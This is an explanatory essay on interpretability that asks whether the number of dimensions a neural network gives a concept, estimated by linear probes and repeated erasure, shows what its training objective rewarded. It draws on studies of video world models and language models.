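# Does the dimensionality a network devotes to a concept reveal what its training objective values?

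## The question and the argument behind it

In machine learning, interpretability researchers study what neural networks learn by examining the numbers the networks compute internally. They sometimes measure how many dimensions a concept takes up, where a concept is any property of the inputs that a person can name and label, such as the direction in which an object moves or the tense of a verb. A concept with more dimensions seems to take up a larger share of the network's room, and it is natural to suppose that training gives more room to whatever it rewards more. If that were right, an auditor judging a finished network could use the number of dimensions to find concepts that training had neglected. The auditor could not identify them from the training loss, which is a single figure for everything the network has learned.

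In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two networks trained to predict masked parts of video clips. About a third of the way through the network, they needed roughly 40 to 50 separate directions to account for all the information about which way a ball was moving, but only about 20 for whether an event was physically possible. An auditor might conclude from these figures that training rewarded the network more for representing motion direction than for representing physical possibility. Joseph and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They wanted to know what form physical information takes, and argued from the counts that it is widely distributed.

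### Layers, directions and probes

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The numbers are activations, and the list that a layer produces for one input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space. The large version of V-JEPA 2 has 1,024 numbers in its list, which fix a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same geometry holds in it. It is the layer's activation space. (A video network produces one such list for each small patch of the clip, and researchers often average over the patches.)

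A direction in activation space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together, such as the first going up by two whenever the second goes down by one. A subspace is everything reachable by combining a given set of directions. One direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane. The dimension of a subspace is its number of independent directions.

Researchers commonly test whether a representation carries a concept by training a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its representations of labelled inputs, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the sign of the total gives the probe's prediction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used the name "probes" for such classifiers and described them as measuring only how well a flat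 boundary separates the classes at a given layer.

Take an imaginary layer with three activations, x, y and z, and four clips of a ball that rolls left or right.

| Clip | Ball rolls | Representation (x, y, z) | Probe A: 2x − y − 3 | Probe B: z − 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | (3, 1, 4) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | right | (4, 2, 5) | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | left | (1, 2, 1) | −3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | left | (2, 3, 0) | −2 | −2.5 |

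Probe A, with weights (2, −1, 0), classifies all four clips correctly. Only movement along that direction changes its score, so adding (1, 2, 0) to a representation leaves the score unchanged, as does adding any amount to z. Probe B, with weights (0, 0, 1), also classifies all four correctly, and its direction is at right angles to probe A's. The number of dimensions counted for "left or right" depends on which direction is deleted first, even though the network is the same. Deleting probe A's direction from every representation still leaves the concept readable by probe B. Every linear probe fails only after probe B's direction is deleted too, so the count is two. If the first probe instead blends both sources, with weights (2, −1, 4), deleting its direction alone makes every linear probe fail, so the count is one.

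### Value to the objective

Training usually adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. The training objective is this loss (or, in some methods, a reward to increase) together with the data on which it is computed. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. One part of the network computes a representation of the masked clip, another part uses it to predict the representation of what the mask hides, and the loss grows with the error of that prediction. VideoMAE-v2 instead learns by reconstructing the missing pixels. Neither loss has a term for motion direction or physical possibility. Representing them reduces the loss only to the extent that it improves the predictions,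 as it may when the hidden patch is where a ball is about to arrive.

In the title question, the value of a concept to the training objective means how much the loss would fall if the network represented the concept better.

The definition needs a starting point from which to measure the fall in loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0 when it doesn't represent motion direction at all, 1.6 when it represents it coarsely and 1.5 when it represents it exactly. The coarse version lowers the loss by 0.4, and the refinement lowers it by another 0.1. An auditor who asks what training has rewarded so far should measure the fall from 2.0 to the network's current loss, while one who suspects neglect wants to know how much the next improvement would lower it. A concept that the network already represents perfectly scores high on the first measure and zero on the second. *Polysemanticity and Capacity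 in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) uses the second. In that paper, a feature is a single variable that the network represents, and its capacity is the fraction of one dimension, between 0 and 1, that a layer gives it. The value of more capacity for feature *i* is then −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which the loss L falls as the capacity Cᵢ rises.

In a full-sized network this is hard to measure, since nobody knows how to improve the representation of one concept without changing the others. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measure something close to it. For each position in a text, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation, which shows how sharply the loss responds to a small shift in each direction. They then calculate what share of the total squared gradient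 falls inside the subspace that a probe has found for a concept. A random subspace of 10 dimensions in a layer of 1,000 would catch about 1 per cent on average. If the concept's subspace catches 4 per cent, that is four times the share expected by chance, which they record as log₂ 4 = 2. Finally, they subtract the same figure for a probe trained on random labels.

Wang and colleagues tracked this measure, which they call Concept Energy, for twelve linguistic concepts during the training of two small language models. Probe performance mostly rose and then levelled off, while Concept Energy often rose and fell, sometimes more than once. Probe performance at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the loss was to the concept during training. Sensitivity is also only a proxy for value. A steep gradient shows that small changes in the representation would change the loss,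 but not that a better representation of the concept would lower it by much.

Value in this sense is separate from what the designers intended. According to Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA was mainly meant to adapt well to tasks such as recognising activities. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and took the clip with the larger prediction error as the impossible one. This method was right 98 per cent of the time on one benchmark, although nobody had trained V-JEPA for that task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

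What the objective values can also differ from what the network uses. A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores, perhaps left over from earlier processing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to predict it from the resulting representations. To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to delete or alter it and see whether the output changes. A network may also fail to learn a concept that would be very useful for the objective.

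The value of a concept to the objective is a difference between two losses, not a goal or preference that the network might be said to hold. Motion direction can have high value to a video encoder's objective even if the encoder has no goals or preferences.

### The five premises

The auditor's inference, written out in full, needs these premises:

1. A concept has a definite dimension in the representation.
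2. Estimators recover that dimension.
3. Training gives a concept more dimension the more the concept lowers the loss.
4. Other influences on dimension are small, or the auditor can correct for them.
5. Departures from an expected dimension then reveal neglected or overweighted concepts.

A concept is neglected if the network represents it less well than a stated purpose requires. An overweighted concept influences the network more than that purpose warrants. The usual example is a shortcut, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray that happens to correlate with a diagnosis. The comparison between motion direction and physical possibility depends on the first four premises, and an audit also needs the fifth.

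The case for premise 1 starts from many findings, which Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) summarise in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. Language models seem to represent many two-way distinctions, such as past against present tense, along single directions, and concepts with several classes, such as parts of speech, in subspaces of few dimensions. Any such subspace has a dimension. The premise is in trouble if a concept has several equally good subspaces, as in the table above, especially if they differ in size. Naowarat and colleagues report something similar for gender and profession in BERT, an older language model. Two standard methods found different subspaces, each of which predicted the concept as well as the full representation did. One method left very little of the concept outside its subspace, while the other left a great deal. An auditor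 could reply by choosing a definition, such as the smallest subspace whose removal stops every linear probe from predicting the concept. The premise would then be true by definition, but the auditor would still need a reason to think that this particular number responds to training.

Premise 2, which concerns how dimensionality is measured, gains some support when an estimate stays the same as the procedure varies. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), the estimated dimension of a language model's subspace for a task stayed between 60 and 70 whether the estimate used more or fewer examples. But that estimate counted the fewest directions that account for 98 per cent of the measured variation, and a threshold of 90 per cent cannot give a larger number and may well give a much smaller one. Some estimators fix the dimension in advance. For a concept with C classes,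 Wang and colleagues take a subspace of C − 1 dimensions, which suits their purpose. An auditor who used this method would find seven dimensions for eight compass headings and one for "possible or impossible", whatever the network had learned. The decisive test is whether an estimator finds the right answer in a network built so that the answer is known beforehand. If it fails, there is no good reason to trust its estimates for other networks.

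The argument depends on premise 3, the only one that connects dimension with reward. The premise is appealing because a layer has fewer dimensions than there are things worth representing, so giving one feature more room leaves less for others. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, less important ones a fraction, and the least important none. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a similar model, in which features of steeply declining importance compete for a limited number of neurons, and the most important are the most cleanly isolated. But these models don't fully account for the auditor's figures. The model of Scherlis and colleagues limits each feature to one dimension, so a concept that takes up 40 must involve many features, or many copies of a few. Premise 3 must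 therefore also hold for the number of features or copies. An experiment could refute the premise by making a concept more useful for lowering the loss, keeping everything else fixed, and finding that the concept's dimension does not grow.

Many other factors might change the count, which is why the argument includes premise 4. A compass heading is circular, so it takes two coordinates to represent continuously, whereas "possible or impossible" takes one. That difference exists before any training. The form of the loss matters too. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) estimated the smallest space in which a model could classify k concepts with at least 99 per cent accuracy on each. For the same concepts, one common loss function needed about k dimensions and another about 2k. An influence that scales every concept's count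 alike is no great threat, because the ratios stay the same. One that affects only some concepts is worse, particularly if the auditor cannot measure it.

The obvious correction is to compare the network with controls that lack the training in question. Garrido and colleagues did this for behaviour. On clips that test whether objects continue to exist when out of sight, trained networks averaged about 86 per cent and untrained copies about 51, where guessing gives 50, so the ability plainly came from training. What a probe can read has been harder to attribute to a particular kind of training. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports on a network of the same general design that learned from fluid simulations. The network beat an untrained copy on three of the quantities tested, but two other controls matched or beat it, one trained on single frames without motion and the other on artificial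 dynamics that obey no fluid physics. Both results concern accuracy, and dimension might behave differently. If dimension counts did follow the same pattern as the probe results, an auditor could not attribute them to the objective.

Premise 5 requires an expected dimension, which the other four premises do not supply. Given premises 1 to 4, a high count shows that a concept was worth a lot to the objective. Whether it was worth too much depends on what the network is for. A network that sorts sports clips may properly need more information about motion direction than one that checks whether goods on a shelf have fallen over. The auditor needs to know how many dimensions the purpose requires, perhaps from a reference network known to serve it well. The premise would gain support if researchers planted a shortcut in the training data and its dimension came out conspicuously high, or if they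 deprived a network of some concept and the count dropped. It would fail if networks that demonstrably rely on a shortcut gave it no more dimensions than sound networks do. With only the two counts from the video networks, the auditor has no expected dimension for either concept and cannot yet tell whether either count is too high or too low.

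## What "the dimension of a concept" can mean

According to premise 1, a concept has a definite dimension in the representation, but several numbers could count as that dimension. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, distinguish five quantities that they think researchers have confused, and the literature on curved surfaces adds a sixth. These numbers can range from 1 to 40 or more for the same concept in the same representation.

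### The definitions

Write X for the representation of an input and Y for the value of the concept there, such as the heading of a ball.

The number of latent variables is the number of underlying quantities that generate the label. A heading has one, its angle. This number depends only on the labelling rule, so it is the same for every network and training cannot change it.

The sufficient linear dimension is the smallest number of directions that contain all the information the representation X has about the concept Y. Formally, it is the smallest r for which some matrix B with r columns satisfies Y ⊥ X | XB, which means that once the r scores XB are known, the rest of X adds no information about Y. The scores must be linear in X, but the prediction of Y can be any function of the scores.

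The cross-covariance rank requires a numerical label. The covariance between an activation and a number in the label is positive if the two tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if there is no straight-line trend. These covariances form a matrix with a row for each activation and a column for each number in the label, and its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. A label coded as a single number gives only one column, so the rank is at most one, whatever the network has learned.

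The guarding rank measures how many dimensions of the representation an edit must change to hide the concept. The edit is a matrix T that turns the representation X into XT. Jin and colleagues fix a class of probes and a baseline error, and an edit guards the concept if no probe in the class has a lower error than the baseline on XT. The guarding rank is the smallest rank of I − T among such edits, where I is the identity matrix. In the earlier table of four clips, the guarding rank against linear probes is one, because deleting the blended direction was enough. It may be higher against a stronger class of probes. The strictest version requires the edited representation to be statistically independent of the concept.

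Intrinsic dimension is a property of the surface on which the concept's examples lie, not of directions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) defines it as the number of degrees of freedom that describe a possibly curved surface with minimal loss of information. A bent wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though locating its points in a room takes three coordinates.

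Four more measures appear in later sections:

- The erasure count is the number of probe directions that a researcher removes, one after another, before a new probe fails.
- The participation ratio counts the directions over which variance spreads.
- Capacity is the measure that Scherlis and colleagues use for a single feature.
- The variance share is the proportion of the representation's variance that the concept's value predicts.

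The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank stay the same if someone multiplies the activations X by an invertible matrix A, which loses no information. The directions B become A⁻¹B and the edit T becomes A⁻¹TA, and neither rank changes. (The erasure count can change, as Jin and colleagues prove.) Once an auditor has fixed the data, the class of probes and the baseline, premise 1 is true of both quantities, though they may still differ from each other.

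### Worked examples

The table gives the values for four idealised concepts. In the first two columns, the concept is a heading θ, equally likely to point in any direction. In the last two, the examples of each value of the concept scatter evenly around their mean.

| Measure | Heading on a flat circle | Heading on a 40-dimensional curve | Two values | k values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
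| Sufficient linear dimension | 2 | 2 without noise, 40 with it | 1 | k − 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | 2 | 2 | 1 | k − 1 |
| Guarding rank, linear probes | 2 | 2 | 1 | k − 1 |
| Guarding rank, full independence | 2 | 40 | 1 | k − 1 |
| Intrinsic dimension, ignoring noise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the flat circle, suppose two activations equal cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the ball's heading, and the others carry no information about it. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the two activations trace a circle. One coordinate locates a point on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But one direction in activation space is not enough to recover the heading. The first activation, cos θ, measures how far the ball is heading to the right, but it has the same value for up-and-right as for down-and-right. Any other single direction gives the same value for some other pair of headings, so the sufficient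 dimension is two.

The cross-covariance rank depends on how the auditor codes the label. If the heading is coded as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), the rank is two, as in the table. If it is coded as the angle itself, from −180 to 180 degrees, the rank is one, because the angle has a straight-line trend with sin θ but not with cos θ. If the label is cos 2θ, which distinguishes horizontal from vertical motion, the rank is zero, because cos 2θ has no straight-line trend with either activation, even though the two activations determine it exactly.

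The second column adds activations for cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ, up to cos 20θ and sin 20θ. The angle still determines all 40 activations, so the points lie on a curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. But the curve bends through all 40 dimensions, so no flat subspace with fewer dimensions contains it. The first pair of activations is enough to recover the heading, so the sufficient dimension stays at two. If every activation also has its own independent noise, each one adds some evidence about the heading, and the sufficient dimension rises to 40.

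Guarding the heading gives similarly divided answers. Deleting the first pair stops linear probes from predicting cos θ and sin θ, because the higher frequencies have no straight-line trend with either. To make the representation independent of the heading, an edit has to delete all 40 dimensions. An auditor could therefore correctly report that this heading has dimension 1, 2 or 40. (Repeated probing for cos θ and sin θ would ideally stop at two here, so the curve doesn't by itself explain the 40 to 50 directions that Joseph and colleagues counted in video networks.)

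For a two-valued concept such as "possible or impossible", the average representation of each value is a point, and two points span a single line. With k values there are k class means, and k − 1 arrows from one mean reach all the others, so the means span at most k − 1 dimensions. The cross-covariance matrix has the same limit. If the label has one yes-or-no column for each value, column j of the matrix is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ), where pⱼ is the frequency of value j, μⱼ is its mean representation, and μ is the overall mean. These k columns add up to zero, so at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent.

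Training cannot raise this ceiling, but it can arrange the means so that they span fewer dimensions. For example, the means for eight headings span only two dimensions instead of seven if they are spaced evenly around a flat circle. Without such an arrangement, they will reach the ceiling, because eight points placed at random in a 1,000-dimensional space are practically certain to span seven dimensions. The number of values alone can therefore set the dimension, even in an untrained network.

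Class means can also miss a concept completely. Suppose the examples of one value form a ring around the examples of the other, with the same centre, so that a circular boundary separates them perfectly. The two means are equal, so the cross-covariance rank is zero and a linear least-squares fit predicts the label no better than guessing.

### What shapes concepts take in language models

A single direction may be enough for a two-way distinction. For categories with more values, Park, Choe and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) that the values form a simplex, the simplest figure with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. The values mammal, bird, reptile and fish would form a tetrahedron, which has three dimensions. They prove that, in general, k values form a simplex of k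 − 1 dimensions, provided that different contexts can shift the model's probabilities among the values freely enough. They tested the theory on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations.

Points with no meaningful arrangement would also give k − 1 dimensions. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a forum post, reran the analysis with five random categories of about a hundred unrelated words each (one included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine"). These categories also formed a simplex. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues more generally that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

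Park replied by further testing a related claim, that vectors at different levels of a hierarchy are at right angles. When the vectors came from separate halves of the data, the right angles disappeared for shuffled words but remained for the real ones. On the simplex, Park said the contribution was defining vectors that have a magnitude as well as a direction, from which the shape follows. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the auditor, because five nonsense categories span four dimensions, just as five real ones would, even though there is no reason a training objective would reward them.

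Days of the week are a better case for learned geometry, because their shape is simpler than the number of values would suggest. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They found candidates using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions out of a large stock. They excluded any feature that a rotation and a shift could split into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Days and months lay in calendar order around circles in both models, as did years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

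Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the circle's coordinates with those of another day, and set the rest of the representation at that word to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole representation. Two dimensions therefore carried most of what the models needed for the task, although seven days could have spanned six dimensions. GPT-2 had the circles too but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, against 31 for Mistral, so having a circle is evidently not enough for calendar arithmetic. The figure of two is also partly a choice, because the clearest circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variance, while the first carried an "intensity" that set the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues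 suggest the whole shape is best thought of as a cone.

The weekday circle has an intrinsic dimension of one only if the points between the days also represent times. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, as expected if the ring represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that interpretation. Clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

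Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation around the ring at a constant speed, starting from an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring. This stepped pattern is weaker evidence than the clock-time results, because the model's scores for the weekday names account for a good part of it. If they are right, the weekday has an intrinsic dimension of zero as a set of points, but in the same layer it can also have dimension one as a fitted curve, two as a plane and up to six as a category.

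Most many-valued concepts have no natural order that could form a circle. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* models them as affine subspaces, which are flat like ordinary subspaces but need not pass through the origin. In *MaxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four language models. They used ten methods to recover a shape for each concept, drew random points from it, and blended each point into the model's activations while the model answered an unrelated prompt. A second language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, how varied the mentions were, and whether the text stayed fluent and on task.

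On a combined scale from 0 to 2, affine subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59 in the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, while the two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to the offset, the vector that moves a subspace away from the origin to the centre of the concept's examples. The single directions lacked an offset, so their lower scores don't by themselves show that these concepts need several dimensions. Random points scattered around the centre in every direction scored 1.39 in this model, although they did much worse in the other three. Affine subspaces of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions mostly scored about the same, with slight gains for some concepts. Because the experimenters chose those sizes in advance and the scores barely differ between them, an auditor can't use the test to determine the dimension of "animal".

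"Concept subspace" can also refer to a probability distribution over directions, which isn't a subspace. To find a more reliable direction for steering the model, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, trained 1,000 probes for each concept, each on a fresh sample of 2,000 labelled texts, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the resulting directions. The distribution extends through every dimension of the layer, even for a yes-or-no concept such as whether a text is about a bird. Its spread partly reflects how much a probe varies with its training sample, so its dimension doesn't show how many dimensions the concept needs.

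### Why intrinsic dimension is too coarse

An auditor who doesn't want to choose between coordinates and codings could use intrinsic dimension, which depends on neither, but it also doesn't measure how strongly a layer represents a concept. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) consider maps that never stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor, which include almost all common network layers. They prove that such a map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension, and that the dimension stays the same if the inverse map has the same property. This covers any smooth change to a circle that a smooth map can undo. The circle of headings would still have an intrinsic dimension of one if it were shrunk to a thousandth of its size or bent through 40 dimensions. A network in which heading dominates a layer's activity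 would therefore get the same result as one in which heading barely affects it.

A fall in intrinsic dimension can show that a layer has lost distinctions. If a layer maps every heading to the same point, the dimension drops from one to zero. But a layer can also lose distinctions without changing the dimension. If it doubles the angle of every heading, it maps each pair of opposite headings, such as left and right, to a single point, but the result is still a circle, so the dimension is still one.

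The measure is even coarser for language models. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many texts of a given length and finitely many representations of them. A finite set of points has dimension zero, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the true intrinsic dimension of these representations is zero in every layer, for both tense and topic. Published estimates are well above zero and often rise through the early layers, which the true dimension cannot do. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates instead reflect how variance is spread across directions.

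The auditor's best reply is that two representations can have the same intrinsic dimension but different linear dimensions, and that this difference affects the network's computation. For example, no straight line separates horizontal from vertical motion on the flat circle, but the sign of cos 2θ separates them on the 40-dimensional curve. Since a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, this distinction is available immediately from the curve but would take further processing to extract from the circle. An objective could well reward this immediate availability, and the number of dimensions the curve spans would reflect it.

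The reply is sound, but it covers only some of the measures and only one kind of emphasis. Without noise, the sufficient dimension is two for both shapes. A circle a thousand times smaller still spans two dimensions, so none of the ranks in the table respond to size. To detect emphasis through size, an auditor needs a measure that depends on variance, such as the participation ratio or the variance share. Those measures change when the activations are rescaled, even if the next layer could undo the rescaling exactly. An auditor therefore can't have a measure that is both independent of coordinates and sensitive to size.

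### The dimension of an objective landscape

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar name for a quantity unrelated to activations, the number of trainable parameters a task requires. The introductory example has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and the loss is zero when each group adds up to its own target. From any solution, the parameters can move in 990 independent directions without raising the loss. The intrinsic dimension of the landscape is the remainder, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

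Li and colleagues trained real networks while letting the parameters move only within a randomly chosen subspace, which they enlarged until performance reached 90 per cent of that of ordinary training. A network with 199,210 parameters that classifies handwritten digits needed about 750 dimensions. Across 20 such networks, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the measured dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. This dimension measures how difficult a whole task is for a type of network, and doesn't show how much of that dimension belongs to any one concept. The digit network's two hidden layers have 200 activations each, so no concept could take up 750 dimensions in either layer.

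## Counting directions by repeated erasure

Premise 2 requires an estimator that recovers a concept's dimension. Researchers often use the erasure count for named concepts, and the figures for the video networks are erasure counts. The procedure automates the steps done by hand in the earlier table of four clips.

### The procedure and its original purpose

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the procedure as iterative nullspace projection. The procedure starts with a set of labeled representations.

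1. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every representation. If w is the direction, scaled to length one, the representation x becomes x − (x·w)w, and the probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

A probe with several outputs has several directions, and step 2 deletes them all.

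Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to hide sensitive attributes from classifiers, for example to stop a program that predicts professions from using gender. The number of rounds hardly matters for that purpose, as long as linear classifiers can no longer find the attribute and the rest of the representation stays useful. But Ravfogel and colleagues also made a claim about the representation itself when they wrote that the gender subspace "is actually spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Later researchers took the number of rounds as an estimate of dimension.

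One of their own experiments shows why this is risky. They took word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and scored each word along the line from "she" to "he". They labelled the 7,500 words at one end male, the 7,500 at the other end female, and another 7,500 near the middle neutral. A single direction therefore determined every label. Before any erasure, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly. After 10 rounds it was right 54.4 per cent of the time, and after 35 rounds 49.3 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the later rounds find other directions that correlate with the same labels. The number of rounds therefore depended on how widely the labels correlated with everything else in the space.

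The count also depended on how well each probe's direction was chosen. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment but deleted the direction from the average male word to the average female word. One deletion hid gender from linear classifiers, whereas the original method needed 10 to 15. The original classifier sets its direction mainly by the words nearest the boundary, so deleting that direction can leave the two averages apart. The extra rounds had seemed to make the embeddings agree better with human ratings of word similarity. But they got the same improvement by deleting random directions after their single targeted one, which suggests that many of the later rounds removed little that was specific to gender.

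### The counts in video networks

To count directions for a ball's heading, Joseph and colleagues generated 392 short clips, combining eight headings, seven speeds and seven starting positions. For physical possibility they used IntPhys, a benchmark of matched clips in which the impossible version departs from the possible one at a single frame. The heading probe predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, so each round deletes two directions. They stopped when the probe predicted less than 10 per cent of the variance in the label (R² below 0.1) or its average error passed 80 degrees, where guessing gives about 90. For possible against impossible, they stopped when accuracy fell below 55 per cent. (The caption to their graph of the counts gives an R² threshold of 0.3 for heading.)

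Their main figures are about 20 directions for physical possibility and 40 to 50 for heading, but they report that the heading count rises to as many as 80 near the output. They also list subspace dimensions for each layer of the large version of V-JEPA 2, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, and these often differ greatly from the main figures.

| Layer | Heading | Speed | Possible or impossible |
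|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 | 114 | 17 | 1 |
| 8 | 136 | 28 | 15 |
| 10 | 66 | 29 | 12 |
| 19 | 128 | 26 | 7 |
| 22 | 400 | 30 | 6 |
| 23 | 400 | 31 | 32 |

At layer 8, a third of the way through the network, the ratio of heading to physical possibility is about nine to one, but in the main figures it is little more than two to one. Part of the gap may come from counting probes in one place and directions in the other. But in a separate steering experiment at layer 8, the sequence for heading ended after 25 probes, which makes 50 directions rather than 136. An auditor comparing the two concepts would reach very different conclusions depending on which figures they used.

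The figure of 400 is also doubtful because it appears in each of the last four layers, which suggests that the procedure reached a preset limit. And if the probes used representations averaged over patches, as most of the paper's probes did, the 392 clips gave 392 points. Those points span at most 392 dimensions, so 400 independent directions could not all have carried information about the heading.

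The count does not consistently rise and fall with how well a probe can read the concept, as it should if it measured emphasis. For physical possibility, the two rise together at first. The count is 1 in the first five layers, where probes perform near chance, and 15 at layer 8, where they begin to perform well. Accuracy then peaks in the middle third of the network and declines towards the output, but the count is highest in the last layer, at 32. For heading, the count is 114 at layer 3, before probes can read heading reliably, which is higher than in some layers where they read it well. The heading counts are highest towards the output, where Joseph and colleagues describe physical information in general as weakening.

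Repeated erasure can count more directions for a concept that probes detect less accurately, because a round counts as a success whenever its probe clears a low threshold. A concept encoded clearly along one direction may be erased in a single round, while one encoded faintly along many may take dozens, even though no probe detects it as accurately. A high count can therefore occur without the concept being better represented, either because the concept is spread out or because each round removes only part of what its probe finds.

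A weak first probe can also keep the count low. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) used the same approach on IntPhys with a smaller network, VideoMAE-base, and found only two or three directions for physical possibility. The first probe was right only 70 per cent of the time, so accuracy had little room to fall before later probes reached chance. Alam also used a different fitting method and trained on 216 clips, so the difference from 20 can't be attributed to the networks alone.

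Joseph and colleagues found further evidence that heading takes many directions when they tried to steer the representation, changing it so that a probe would read a heading of their choice. They trained a sequence of erasure probes on 240 clips and a separate probe on 103 other clips, where it read the true heading almost perfectly. They then altered the representations of those 103 clips so that the erasure probes would all predict 90 degrees. Before steering, the separate probe's reading was on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Steering with one to five of the erasure probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9. This is good evidence that heading is redundantly present along many of the layer's directions. However, the test measured what another probe read at the same layer, so it doesn't show that the network itself uses all of them.

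### A one-dimensional concept with a count of two

Jin and colleagues prove that the count can be wrong even with unlimited data and perfectly fitted probes. Their simplest example has two independent random quantities, S and N, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. The concept is whether S is positive or negative, and N has nothing to do with it. The representation has two activations:

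x₁ = S + aN and x₂ = N,

where a is a fixed number. Whatever a is, one dimension is enough. The score x₁ − ax₂ equals S, so the direction (1, −a) holds everything there is to know about the concept. One deletion can also hide it completely, since setting x₁ to zero leaves only N. The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are both one.

A probe fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each activation with the label. With the rows of each matrix separated by semicolons,

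Σ = [1 + a², a; a, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [1, −a; −a, 1 + a²].

Only x₁ contains S, so c is proportional to (1, 0), and the weights are proportional to (1, −a). The first probe therefore finds the ideal direction and recovers S exactly.

Deleting that direction leaves only the direction at right angles to it, (a, 1). The score along it is

a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N.

If a is zero, this is just N, so the second probe fails and the count is one. For any other value of a, the score still contains some S, so the second probe succeeds. Deleting its direction leaves nothing, so the count is two. Jin and colleagues show that the result also holds for probes with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

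The erasure fails because the direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the direction in which the representation moves when the concept changes. Changing S moves only x₁, but the probe also puts a weight of −a on x₂ to cancel the noise that N adds to x₁. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −a), therefore removes its score but not all of the effect of S. If a = 1, the remaining score is S + 2N, and S still accounts for a fifth of its variance.

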